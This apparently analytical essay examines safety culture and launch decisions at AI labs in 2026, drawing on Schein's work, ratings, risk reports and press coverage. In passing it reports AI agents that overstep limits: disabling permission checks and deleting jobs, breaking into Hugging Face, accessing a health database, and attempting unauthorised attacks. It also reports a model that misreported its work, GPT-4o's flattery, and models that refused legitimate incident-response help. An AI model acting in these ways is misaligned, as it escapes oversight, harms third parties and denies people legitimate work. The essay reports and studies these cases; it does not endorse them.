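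Isaac and Conger reported in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that Sam Altman told an employee meeting in September 2026 that OpenAI was willing to slow development alongside rival labs. Within days he publicly agreed with an essay by Dario Amodei calling for a slower pace. But the offer committed OpenAI to little, since it depended on rivals, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives its leaders a reason to keep growing. An Anthropic researcher had also just resigned with a public warning, and some employees were pressing executives for a pause, so a leader who cared little about safety might have said the same thing. OpenAI's later decisions about its own training runs and launches are much better evidence of his priorities.

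### Who is telling the story?

Leaks come mostly from people who are worried or angry enough to risk their jobs, and reporters choose the most striking ones. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, which is good evidence that the fear exists but doesn't show how common it is in companies with thousands of employees. After the Anthropic researcher resigned, a colleague wrote in a staff group chat that his warning was "what we've all been saying". "All" may mean only the people in that chat, who probably joined it because they already shared the concern. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), another printing of Isaac and Conger's report, mentions encrypted chats and private dinners among researchers at several labs. This could be a subculture in Schein's sense, and it reveals little about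 the people who build or sell products.

A company may have few leaks because its staff can settle problems internally, which is why the Future of Life Institute counts a low number of leaks as a sign of a healthy culture. It may also have few leaks because it keeps secrets well or because staff fear getting caught.

Company statements tend to favor the company. Communications staff and lawyers write them for investors, regulators and possible recruits, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to list their shares when the September reports appeared. The statements are still fairly reliable on dates, appointments and formal decisions, which a company would be foolish to misstate. If a company dismisses someone for misconduct, privacy rules may stop it from explaining even when it has a good answer, and the public then hears only the critic's version.

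Former employees know the company and no longer depend on its goodwill, but exit agreements have silenced some of them, and those who speak are not typical. Someone who resigns over safety has a reason to say so publicly, whereas someone who leaves for a higher salary usually does not. The non-profit Palisade Research filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had published 12 of the 22 when the Czech news site Smartmania covered them in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade acknowledged that the sample was unrepresentative, since it had found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were the most willing to take part, and safety teams were over-represented. The only interviewee from Anthropic no longer worked there. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, said he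 would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risks. If many others think like him, the people who remain on safety teams will be more hopeful than those who have left, whatever the lab is like.

The silence of staff who stay is the hardest evidence to interpret. They may be content, busy, afraid, or waiting for their shares to rise. In *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, Mousicos (2026) reported on a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves because they feared for their reputations, though AI workers are a much larger group than the staff of frontier labs. Research on older disasters also suggests that silence is not reassuring. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) are sceptical of warnings about AI as a disaster in itself, but they argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people usually knew about the hazards behind accidents such as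 the Challenger explosion and did not act on them. They list "no bad news" cultures and permanent rush work among the common preconditions.

Employees sometimes speak out together, but signing a letter may not take much courage. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed one in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to pace automated AI development. According to Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it too. An Anthropic employee risked little by signing alongside him, so the signature does not show whether that employee would feel able to criticise the company.

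### What the published ratings measure

For the summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew about from A to F, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades. The evidence was mainly documents the companies had published, along with safety tests of their models, press reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that its focus on documentable practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

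A safety framework is a company's published account of how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, looking only at the documents. The criteria came from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which adapted methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it never mentioned and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

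| Lab | Future of Life Institute: overall grade | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | Stelling and colleagues: overall score | Risk governance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | 5.7 | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | C | C | 5.4 | 33% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | 5.6 | 20% | 12% |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 4.7 | 21% | 15% |
| xAI | F | F | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |

Both assessments rank Anthropic first and xAI last among the five labs, but they are not independent, since the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and several members of its panel share its concerns. These concerns probably affect how harsh the grades are more than the order of the labs.

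Three of the 65 criteria concern culture. On the one called risk culture, eight of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less, meaning they barely mentioned it. Outsiders can learn little about the companies' cultures from these scores or from the higher ones. Anthropic got 50% for compulsory security training, and xAI got 50% for writing that it might survey employees on how they expect AI to develop. Staff could answer such a survey fully without revealing whether they dare to object to a launch.

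xAI scored 75% on whether staff can speak up, because it promises in its framework to protect whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI's whistleblowing policy 1 out of 10 after looking for details such as deadlines, appeals and examples of forbidden retaliation. Both scores are based on what xAI has written, so neither shows what happens to an employee who complains. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, although it had committed in its framework to sharing such results.

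In Schein's terms, both ratings mostly grade espoused values. Even changes in the documents are hard to interpret. Google DeepMind named three internal councils in one version of its framework and replaced them with an "appropriate governance function" in the next. That could mean weaker oversight, or only a less detailed description of the same oversight. Companies also have a legal reason to be vague, since California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework.

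The index's closest measure of what companies actually do is an indicator called Reporting Culture, which covers dismissals, lawsuits, exit agreements and leaks. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their whistleblowing policies. Schein recommended this kind of comparison between claims and behaviour, but here it relies on a handful of publicised cases for each company. One case listed under Google DeepMind concerns a Google sales employee in Britain, and a judge dismissed her claims. The institute found no cases for DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai. Some reviewers said this left them little to evaluate, while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation.

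### Asking the staff

An anonymous survey is the obvious way to find out what staff think their leaders value. The institute's standard for a good reporting culture includes a survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but none of its entries on the nine companies cites one. Researchers in the LOCI trials got better data from clinics on what staff thought their managers valued.

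Other sources are only partial substitutes. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a government-commissioned report whose co-author said that the level of concern "is difficult to overstate", but this doesn't show what proportion of employees were concerned. Smartmania also mentions a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which 1,489 people answered, about a tenth of those approached. They gave a median probability of 10% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly lasting harm. A person's view of that risk doesn't show whether they trust their employer or fear their manager.

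The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders who want to report risks, has designed a survey that comes closer. It is anonymous and open to employees of all five labs and Microsoft AI. AIWI plans to publish a report but will not compare or rank companies, so that staff gain nothing by making their employer look better or worse. That should make the answers more honest, but it also means outsiders will not learn from the report which lab's staff are most afraid to speak.

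## What do lab leaders measure and set targets for?

The president of a company once asked the management scholar Douglas McGregor to set up a training programme for his managers. McGregor asked whether he really cared about developing managers, and when the president said he did, advised him to tie bonuses to it and check progress regularly. The president told his senior managers that half of each one's annual bonus would depend on what they had done to develop their immediate subordinates, and that he would ask them about it every quarter. The president suggested no programme himself, but over two years the managers assembled one, much of it from scattered work already under way. Schein, who retells the story, thought the bonus mattered less than having to report to the president every three months.

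Employees learn in the same way from a leader's silence, as they did at DEC when Olsen said nothing about overspending. Schein sums this up as "you get what you settle for".

An outsider can look for the parts of the president's method in an AI lab's goals: a person who has to answer, a date when that person will be asked again, and a consequence. OpenAI's goals for ChatGPT and automating research have more of these than its safety goals do. The difference is less clear at Anthropic, because it reports on risk at regular intervals.

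### Users and revenue

On 1 December 2025, Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red" over ChatGPT, which then had more than 800 million weekly users. Google had just released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's model on independent tests, and Altman told staff that this was a critical time for ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). He wanted it to be faster, more reliable and more personal, according to AP's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares 'code red' to improve ChatGPT* (2025). Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'* adds that the teams involved held daily calls and that some staff moved to ChatGPT temporarily. Invezz (2025) reported that red is the highest of OpenAI's three internal alarm levels, and that the company shelved work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

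Altman's "code red" memo meets most of the tests for a readable signal. All the staff received it, daily calls kept returning to it, and it cost OpenAI advertising revenue, at least for a while. It also shows that Altman was not simply chasing sales, since he put product quality ahead of a new source of income. He was vague about what quality meant, though. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports, citing people familiar with the memo, that he called for a "surge" without specifying which fixes came first.

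OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, gave a more ordinary explanation a week later, telling a conference that many businesses occasionally declare a code red to sharpen their focus (Fortune, 2025). He has a point, since Google had declared one over ChatGPT three years earlier, and most chief executives would react if a rival overtook their main product. We can therefore learn little about Altman in particular from the memo alone.

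Altman's later actions are better evidence. Early in 2026, ten current and former employees described a shift of resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this and said long-term research still took most of the company's compute. Altman later asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and focus on the core ChatGPT business, and OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. By then staff had heard much the same message several times, which by Schein's rule teaches them more than a single alarm would.

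It is harder to observe how lab leaders use revenue to manage their companies. Companies growing this fast usually quote a run rate, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. The Irish Times reported that OpenAI had to convince investors it would earn enough to justify a $500 billion valuation, but not how often Altman reviews the figures or what happens to a manager who misses a target. If OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares as planned, they will have to report revenue to shareholders on a fixed schedule, whatever their leaders care about, and investors will ask about it every quarter.

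### Automating research

In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI would have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a more capable automated researcher by March 2028 (eWeek, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*). OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built the intern. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

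The post gives figures on how OpenAI's researchers use agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. For every day of human work, the research organisation got 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents. Agents were succeeding at more of the tasks researchers gave them, but someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

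Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. eWeek noted that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Both points are right, but OpenAI also volunteered the figure on human help, even though it weakens the company's claim. It is unclear what would have happened if OpenAI had missed its target date.

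The same weekend, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post on the dangers of accelerating AI progress. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he called on companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules. His position is coherent, since a person can want to know how to automate research and still want the industry to move carefully. But OpenAI's researchers had a dated goal for speeding up and only an undated hope for slowing down. Schein would expect staff to follow the goal, especially if their managers keep asking about it.

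Anthropic publishes a similar measure. On 17 September it announced that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development as of August. It put the share at under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that the announcement came with three measurements of the pace of AI development.

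Anthropic presented this index as a measure of speed, not a goal, and five days earlier Dario Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. The index's rise may therefore worry Anthropic's leaders as much as it pleases them. When leaders pay attention to something, staff learn that it matters, but not whether they should want more of it. Staff could see a rising index as an achievement or a warning, depending on what their managers say about it.

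### Thresholds, risk reports and monitoring

Safety measures at these companies mostly work as conditions that trigger stronger safeguards. A capability threshold, for example, is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a lab promises to strengthen its safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its new model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for cyber attacks in its Preparedness Framework, and it restricted Astra to more secure research environments. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the kind of training that OpenAI analysed. Computing power for its other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

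Within days, the threshold had significantly disrupted work on Astra. It disrupted OpenAI's research as a whole much less, because researchers found other uses for the machines. OpenAI drew this conclusion itself, and suggested that discussions about slowing AI down should also cover what happens to the compute freed by new controls.

Anthropic's main recurring safety measure is its risk report, a public assessment of the dangers its models pose. It publishes one every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed the part on automated research. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning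 threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that Anthropic seemed to have passed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

The risk report came out in mid-August and METR's review on 5 November. For nearly twelve weeks, the public had only the company's own account of where it stood, and the company and METR still disagreed after the review. A product team, by contrast, can usually tell the same week whether it has lost users.

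The least visible measure is the share of a lab's internal AI activity that anyone monitors. The August report describes an incident, retold on the personal site rud.is (2026), involving an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor checked automatically. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found the agents only because of the deletion. The company thinks the agent was trying to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no record to check. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its log monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of the sensitive clusters.

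OpenAI has said it expanded its monitoring after July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It reports, to one decimal place, how much work its agents do, but gives no figure for how much of that work it monitors.

### Do safety measures have deadlines and owners?

| Measure | Who sees it | How often | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
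| ChatGPT's quality and use (OpenAI) | All staff, and the public through leaks | Daily calls during the code red | Staff move to ChatGPT and other products wait |
| Automated intern and researcher (OpenAI) | Staff and the public | Deadlines in September 2026 and March 2028 | Unknown, since OpenAI says it met the first |
| Share of research Claude leads (Anthropic) | Staff and the public | Figures for February and August 2026 | No public target to miss |
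| Capability thresholds (both) | Staff, and the public when the company announces a result | When a new model or new evidence appears | Tighter security and restricted use |
| Risk report (Anthropic) | The public, with a fuller version for some reviewers | Every three to six months | Criticism from reviewers |
| Monitoring coverage (both) | Mainly staff | No public schedule | New controls after an incident |

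The risk report comes closest to the president's quarterly question. Staff have to write it on a schedule, and outsiders read it. But it requires staff to describe the risks, which is easier than reducing them. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published a safety roadmap, which sets out the work it plans to do.

OpenAI has set a target date for its automated researcher but not for making such a system safe. It says it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself, and that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace. It is reasonable not to set a safety deadline, because nobody can schedule the solution to an unsolved research problem, and a team under pressure to meet a deadline might declare success too early. A rule that keeps a model in a secure environment until it meets a standard can be stricter than any target date.

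This defence does not cover monitoring. Checking the logs of every agent on a sensitive cluster is an engineering job, and a company can give it a percentage target, a manager and a deadline, as it does for a product launch. A leader could also ask about it at the start of every meeting, as Alcoa's chief executive did about accidents. Lab leaders may do this in private, but if they do not, staff mostly hear about monitoring after it has failed.

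Ownership is harder to judge. At Anthropic, co-founder Sam McCandlish says he leads much of the safety work, so it has an owner near the top. Engadget reported that OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team that assessed catastrophic risks and gave areas such as biological and cyber threats to senior staff in separate teams. That may put responsibility closer to the people who build the models, or it may leave nobody answerable for the whole. An owner also needs the means to do the job. Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on how its models should behave, left for Anthropic around the turn of 2026. Two people familiar with her exit told a newspaper that her mission to protect the mental health of users who grew attached to ChatGPT had been "impossible". She did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

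### When a measure becomes a target

More targets would not necessarily make the labs safer. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops measuring well once people make it a target. Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical relationships tended to break down when the authorities tried to use them for control.

A measure is usually a by-product of what people want. A useful chatbot attracts users, so the number of users indicates how useful it is. Once a team must raise that number, it will look for the easiest way to do so, and some easy ways, such as making the chatbot more flattering, do not make it more useful. OpenAI's GPT-4o became too flattering in 2025 after the company gave users' ratings more weight in training.

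Measures of research automation are just as easy to inflate. A researcher who leaves several agents running overnight on a doubtful idea adds to the agents' working hours without adding to knowledge. Anthropic's managers could raise the share of work Claude leads by giving it more of the tasks that are easy for it. OpenAI admits that measures such as the amount of code its researchers produce are easy to gather and hard to interpret. It thinks agents' success rate on real tasks would be more useful, but says this measure is complex to develop and validate.

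Even the president's question may have had this problem. His managers built their programme largely out of things they were already doing. Schein says this served the company well, but managers who have to report something every quarter also have a reason to relabel existing work. The president at least kept his question open-ended, which makes it harder to satisfy with a single number.

A lab that sets a safety threshold is tempted to stay under it. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two. In that version, Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97,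 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic let METR read the private version, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide the number. But when a report has to put a figure above or below a threshold, a gap of 0.03 can decide the headline, even when the uncertainty is many times larger.

### Published figures and internal ones

Leaders choose which figures to publish, and they may run the company by different ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they publish data on automation partly to influence people outside. OpenAI wants to encourage other companies to disclose more, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that self-improving AI could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. These are reasonable aims, but they mean a published index may be a message to governments rather than something managers discuss every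 week.

METR's longer investigation shows how much a lab's internal data can differ from what the public sees. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its researchers. They estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before (uncertainty range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate includes unreleased models. According to thezvi, someone looking only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed.

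In informal polls on the company's chat system and in interviews, staff using the most capable internal model gave a still higher figure, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The two numbers measure different things, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. But a leader who watched the polls would form a very different idea of the company's speed from one who watched the test scores.

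Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy. His argument is plausible, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's competitive position, and an outsider cannot tell which reason mattered more.

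Some evidence suggests that the published measures are not only for show. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the February 2026 risk report, lists internal monitoring for signs of acceleration among the private evidence Anthropic gave the reviewers. Anthropic was therefore tracking the subject months before it published its index. Altman wrote the code red memo for his staff, which makes it a different kind of evidence, although a chief executive with thousands of employees has to expect a leak.

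METR's access to Anthropic's data and researchers is the closest thing available on these companies to the way Schein worked. But METR set out to find how fast the research was going, not to record what Anthropic's leaders ask their managers about each week.

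## How do leaders decide whether to launch a model or hold it back?

For most of the year, an AI company's leaders can praise both speed and caution, but a launch forces them to choose. If tests find a problem in the last week, they have to delay the launch, limit who gets the model, or release it anyway, and many of their staff will know which they did. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held models back, but mostly for a few weeks or from some customers. OpenAI went furthest when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. That decision is hard to interpret because the model's faults would have both worried safety researchers and annoyed customers.

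### Who has the last word

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group studies the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. Sam Altman, or someone he appoints, then decides, and can reject the advice. The board of directors can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* describes the Safety and Security Committee as having final approval on safety decisions, which is more power than the 2025 framework gave it. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on making models do what people intend, joined the committee in September 2026. He has warned of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near future, so he is likely to use whatever power the committee has.

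Under Anthropic's rules until February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to launch a model. Two co-founders had held the officer's post in turn. Before going ahead, the chief executive and the officer had to share their reasoning with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint most of the directors. Google DeepMind's framework no longer identifies the body that approves launches, so outsiders cannot tell whether Demis Hassabis, a council or Google's executives decide.

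In each company, the people who assess the risk work for the people who want the launch. An advantage is that a chief executive can weigh risks against benefits and take the blame for a bad decision. But it also means staff learn how much the procedure matters by watching what happens when the advice conflicts with what leaders want.

### Launches before 2026

Some early lessons were discouraging. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an article in The Atlantic based on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. Before briefly removing Altman in 2023, the board found that he had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the protocols of the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with Microsoft that reviewed releases.

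In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had squeezed their tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date in May, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before testing was complete. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment research, resigned within days of the launch and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024).

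GPT-4o did not turn out to pose catastrophic risks, but the hurry could still teach staff that testing has to fit the launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to examine a model now had days. OpenAI's explanation, that it had automated many of the tests, is plausible, but automation doesn't help much with dangers nobody has yet thought to test for. xAI released Grok 4 that July without the promised model card and published one only the following month.

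### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that if its models became dangerous enough to need safeguards it had not yet built, it would pause training until it had built them, regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the promise conditional. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

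The argument for the change is that a pause by one company achieves little if the others carry on. The most capable models would then come from companies that had not paused, and the careful company would have less influence over how the industry develops. But companies are most tempted to skimp on safeguards in a close race, which is when the promise lapses under the new wording. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that in November 2026 the research group Epoch AI's index of capabilities put the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI about level. Anthropic's leaders also judge for themselves whether they have a lead, partly from internal models that outsiders cannot see.

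According to Axios, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

Schein would not have expected a charter to teach much by itself. Staff who never saw the old promise stop anything may have lost little when leaders removed it. Others may have learned that leaders will rewrite a rule before it becomes hard to keep, or may have respected them for withdrawing a promise they expected to break. At about the same time, Anthropic was refusing to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude, and lost a contract as a result. The same leaders relaxed one commitment and kept another, so neither decision is a good guide to how they treat commitments in general.

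### Claude Mythos and the price of restriction

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company offered it to several dozen organisations to help them repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

Sceptics could point to other reasons for holding the model back. A very large model is expensive to run, and a company short of computing capacity may prefer to limit access. Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is. OpenAI faced the same suspicion in 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months.

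Anthropic's later releases weaken the capacity explanation. In November it released Claude Fable 5.2 to all customers and Claude Mythos 5.2 mainly to organisations that pass its verification programmes. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a round-up compiled from the companies' own pages, they are the same underlying model at the same price, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Capacity can't explain why Anthropic will sell a customer Fable but not Mythos. The November releases don't settle why Anthropic offered no public version in April, but they suggest that restricting access had become a regular practice. Commercial pressure also affects the safeguards. Anthropic promoted Fable 5.2 partly by saying it blocked about 55% fewer legitimate requests than the previous version.

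### GPT-6 Astra, late and in stages

OpenAI slowed Astra's release and expanded its safety testing after finding in August that the model might have reached the "critical" level for cyber attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal.

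By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met this definition and had decided to release it anyway. The Preparedness Framework allows that if the safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough, and *Path to Astra* (2026) presents OpenAI's evidence that they did. In tests with prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks in a simulated environment with tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

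OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself. The UK's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result from its own simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to launch an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches a victim through the software it relies on. The two sets of tests measured different things, so both may be right. But a leader who wanted to launch could use OpenAI's results to justify it, even though the institute's results gave a reason to wait.

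Astra's release began on 3 September, but at first only a small group of testers, including the US government, got its full cyber abilities. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, and accepted this. Blocking legitimate work can also harm safety. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's models refused to help the victims respond, so the victims used a Chinese open-source model.

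Forlini's report also gives two reasons for caution about OpenAI's explanation. A spokesperson said the launch was some weeks late partly because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", so some of the delay had nothing to do with Astra's own abilities. OpenAI also regards sales of cyber defence as a critical source of revenue and a priority for its new head of sales, and giving vetted defenders the strongest version first is a good way to win those customers as well as sensible security policy. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered rollout frustrated other users, and that Altman apologised and promised wider access soon. Staff could take his apology for a restriction the company had just called necessary as ordinary courtesy, or as a sign of which complaints get his attention fastest.

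### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two unnamed safety evaluations. The model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe.

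One improvement was that the model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its limits. Customers want an agent that finishes the job, but a persistent agent is also more likely to go around an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose. OpenAI gave up some persistence for control, and a senior safety employee publicly explained why. Staff who heard that could reasonably conclude that the safety team's objections count. It is not clear from the published accounts whether Jain's team persuaded Altman or he had already decided.

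There are several rival explanations:

- Cost. On 29 September OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI described as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price. With GPT-6 Astra already on sale, customers lost an improvement but had plenty to buy.
- Quality. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product, and a company that cared only about revenue might have held it back for a few weeks.
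- Publicity. The news came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, where it made more than 20 announcements, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Companies don't usually choose to open a product event with news of a failure, so this counts slightly against a publicity motive. But Altman had just endorsed calls for a slower pace, and the shelving made that look sincere.
- Government pressure. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, mentions the recent discovery that an OpenAI model had accessed an Australian health database. The day after the announcement, Altman and other executives signed a promise at the White House to police themselves.

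None of these rules out the stated reason. Together they mean a leader with quite different values might have made the same choice, which limits what the decision shows about Altman.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

OpenAI calls its general approach to launches "iterative deployment". The company releases a model, watches how people use and misuse it, fixes the faults, and applies what it has learned to the next model. The case for this is that no test can anticipate what hundreds of millions of users will do, and that small failures now are better than a large one later.

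David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and attacked this approach in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express. He argued that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. If one caused an irreversible loss of control, the company might not get a chance to learn from it. He wrote that OpenAI needed "something much closer to perfection the first time" (*AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*).

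He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. He also wanted new science to ensure that models behave well when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before anyone builds much more capable systems.

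Robinson's complaint was about culture in nearly Schein's sense. He described an "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, among people who had succeeded through extreme confidence. OpenAI has good reasons for that optimism, since its success came from releasing ChatGPT early and fixing it in public. Schein would expect a group to keep an approach that had worked so well and to find it hard to see as a choice. Robinson added that everyone was too busy sprinting to the next launch to consider major changes. He thought he should perhaps have stayed and argued for them, but that the pace made this next to impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

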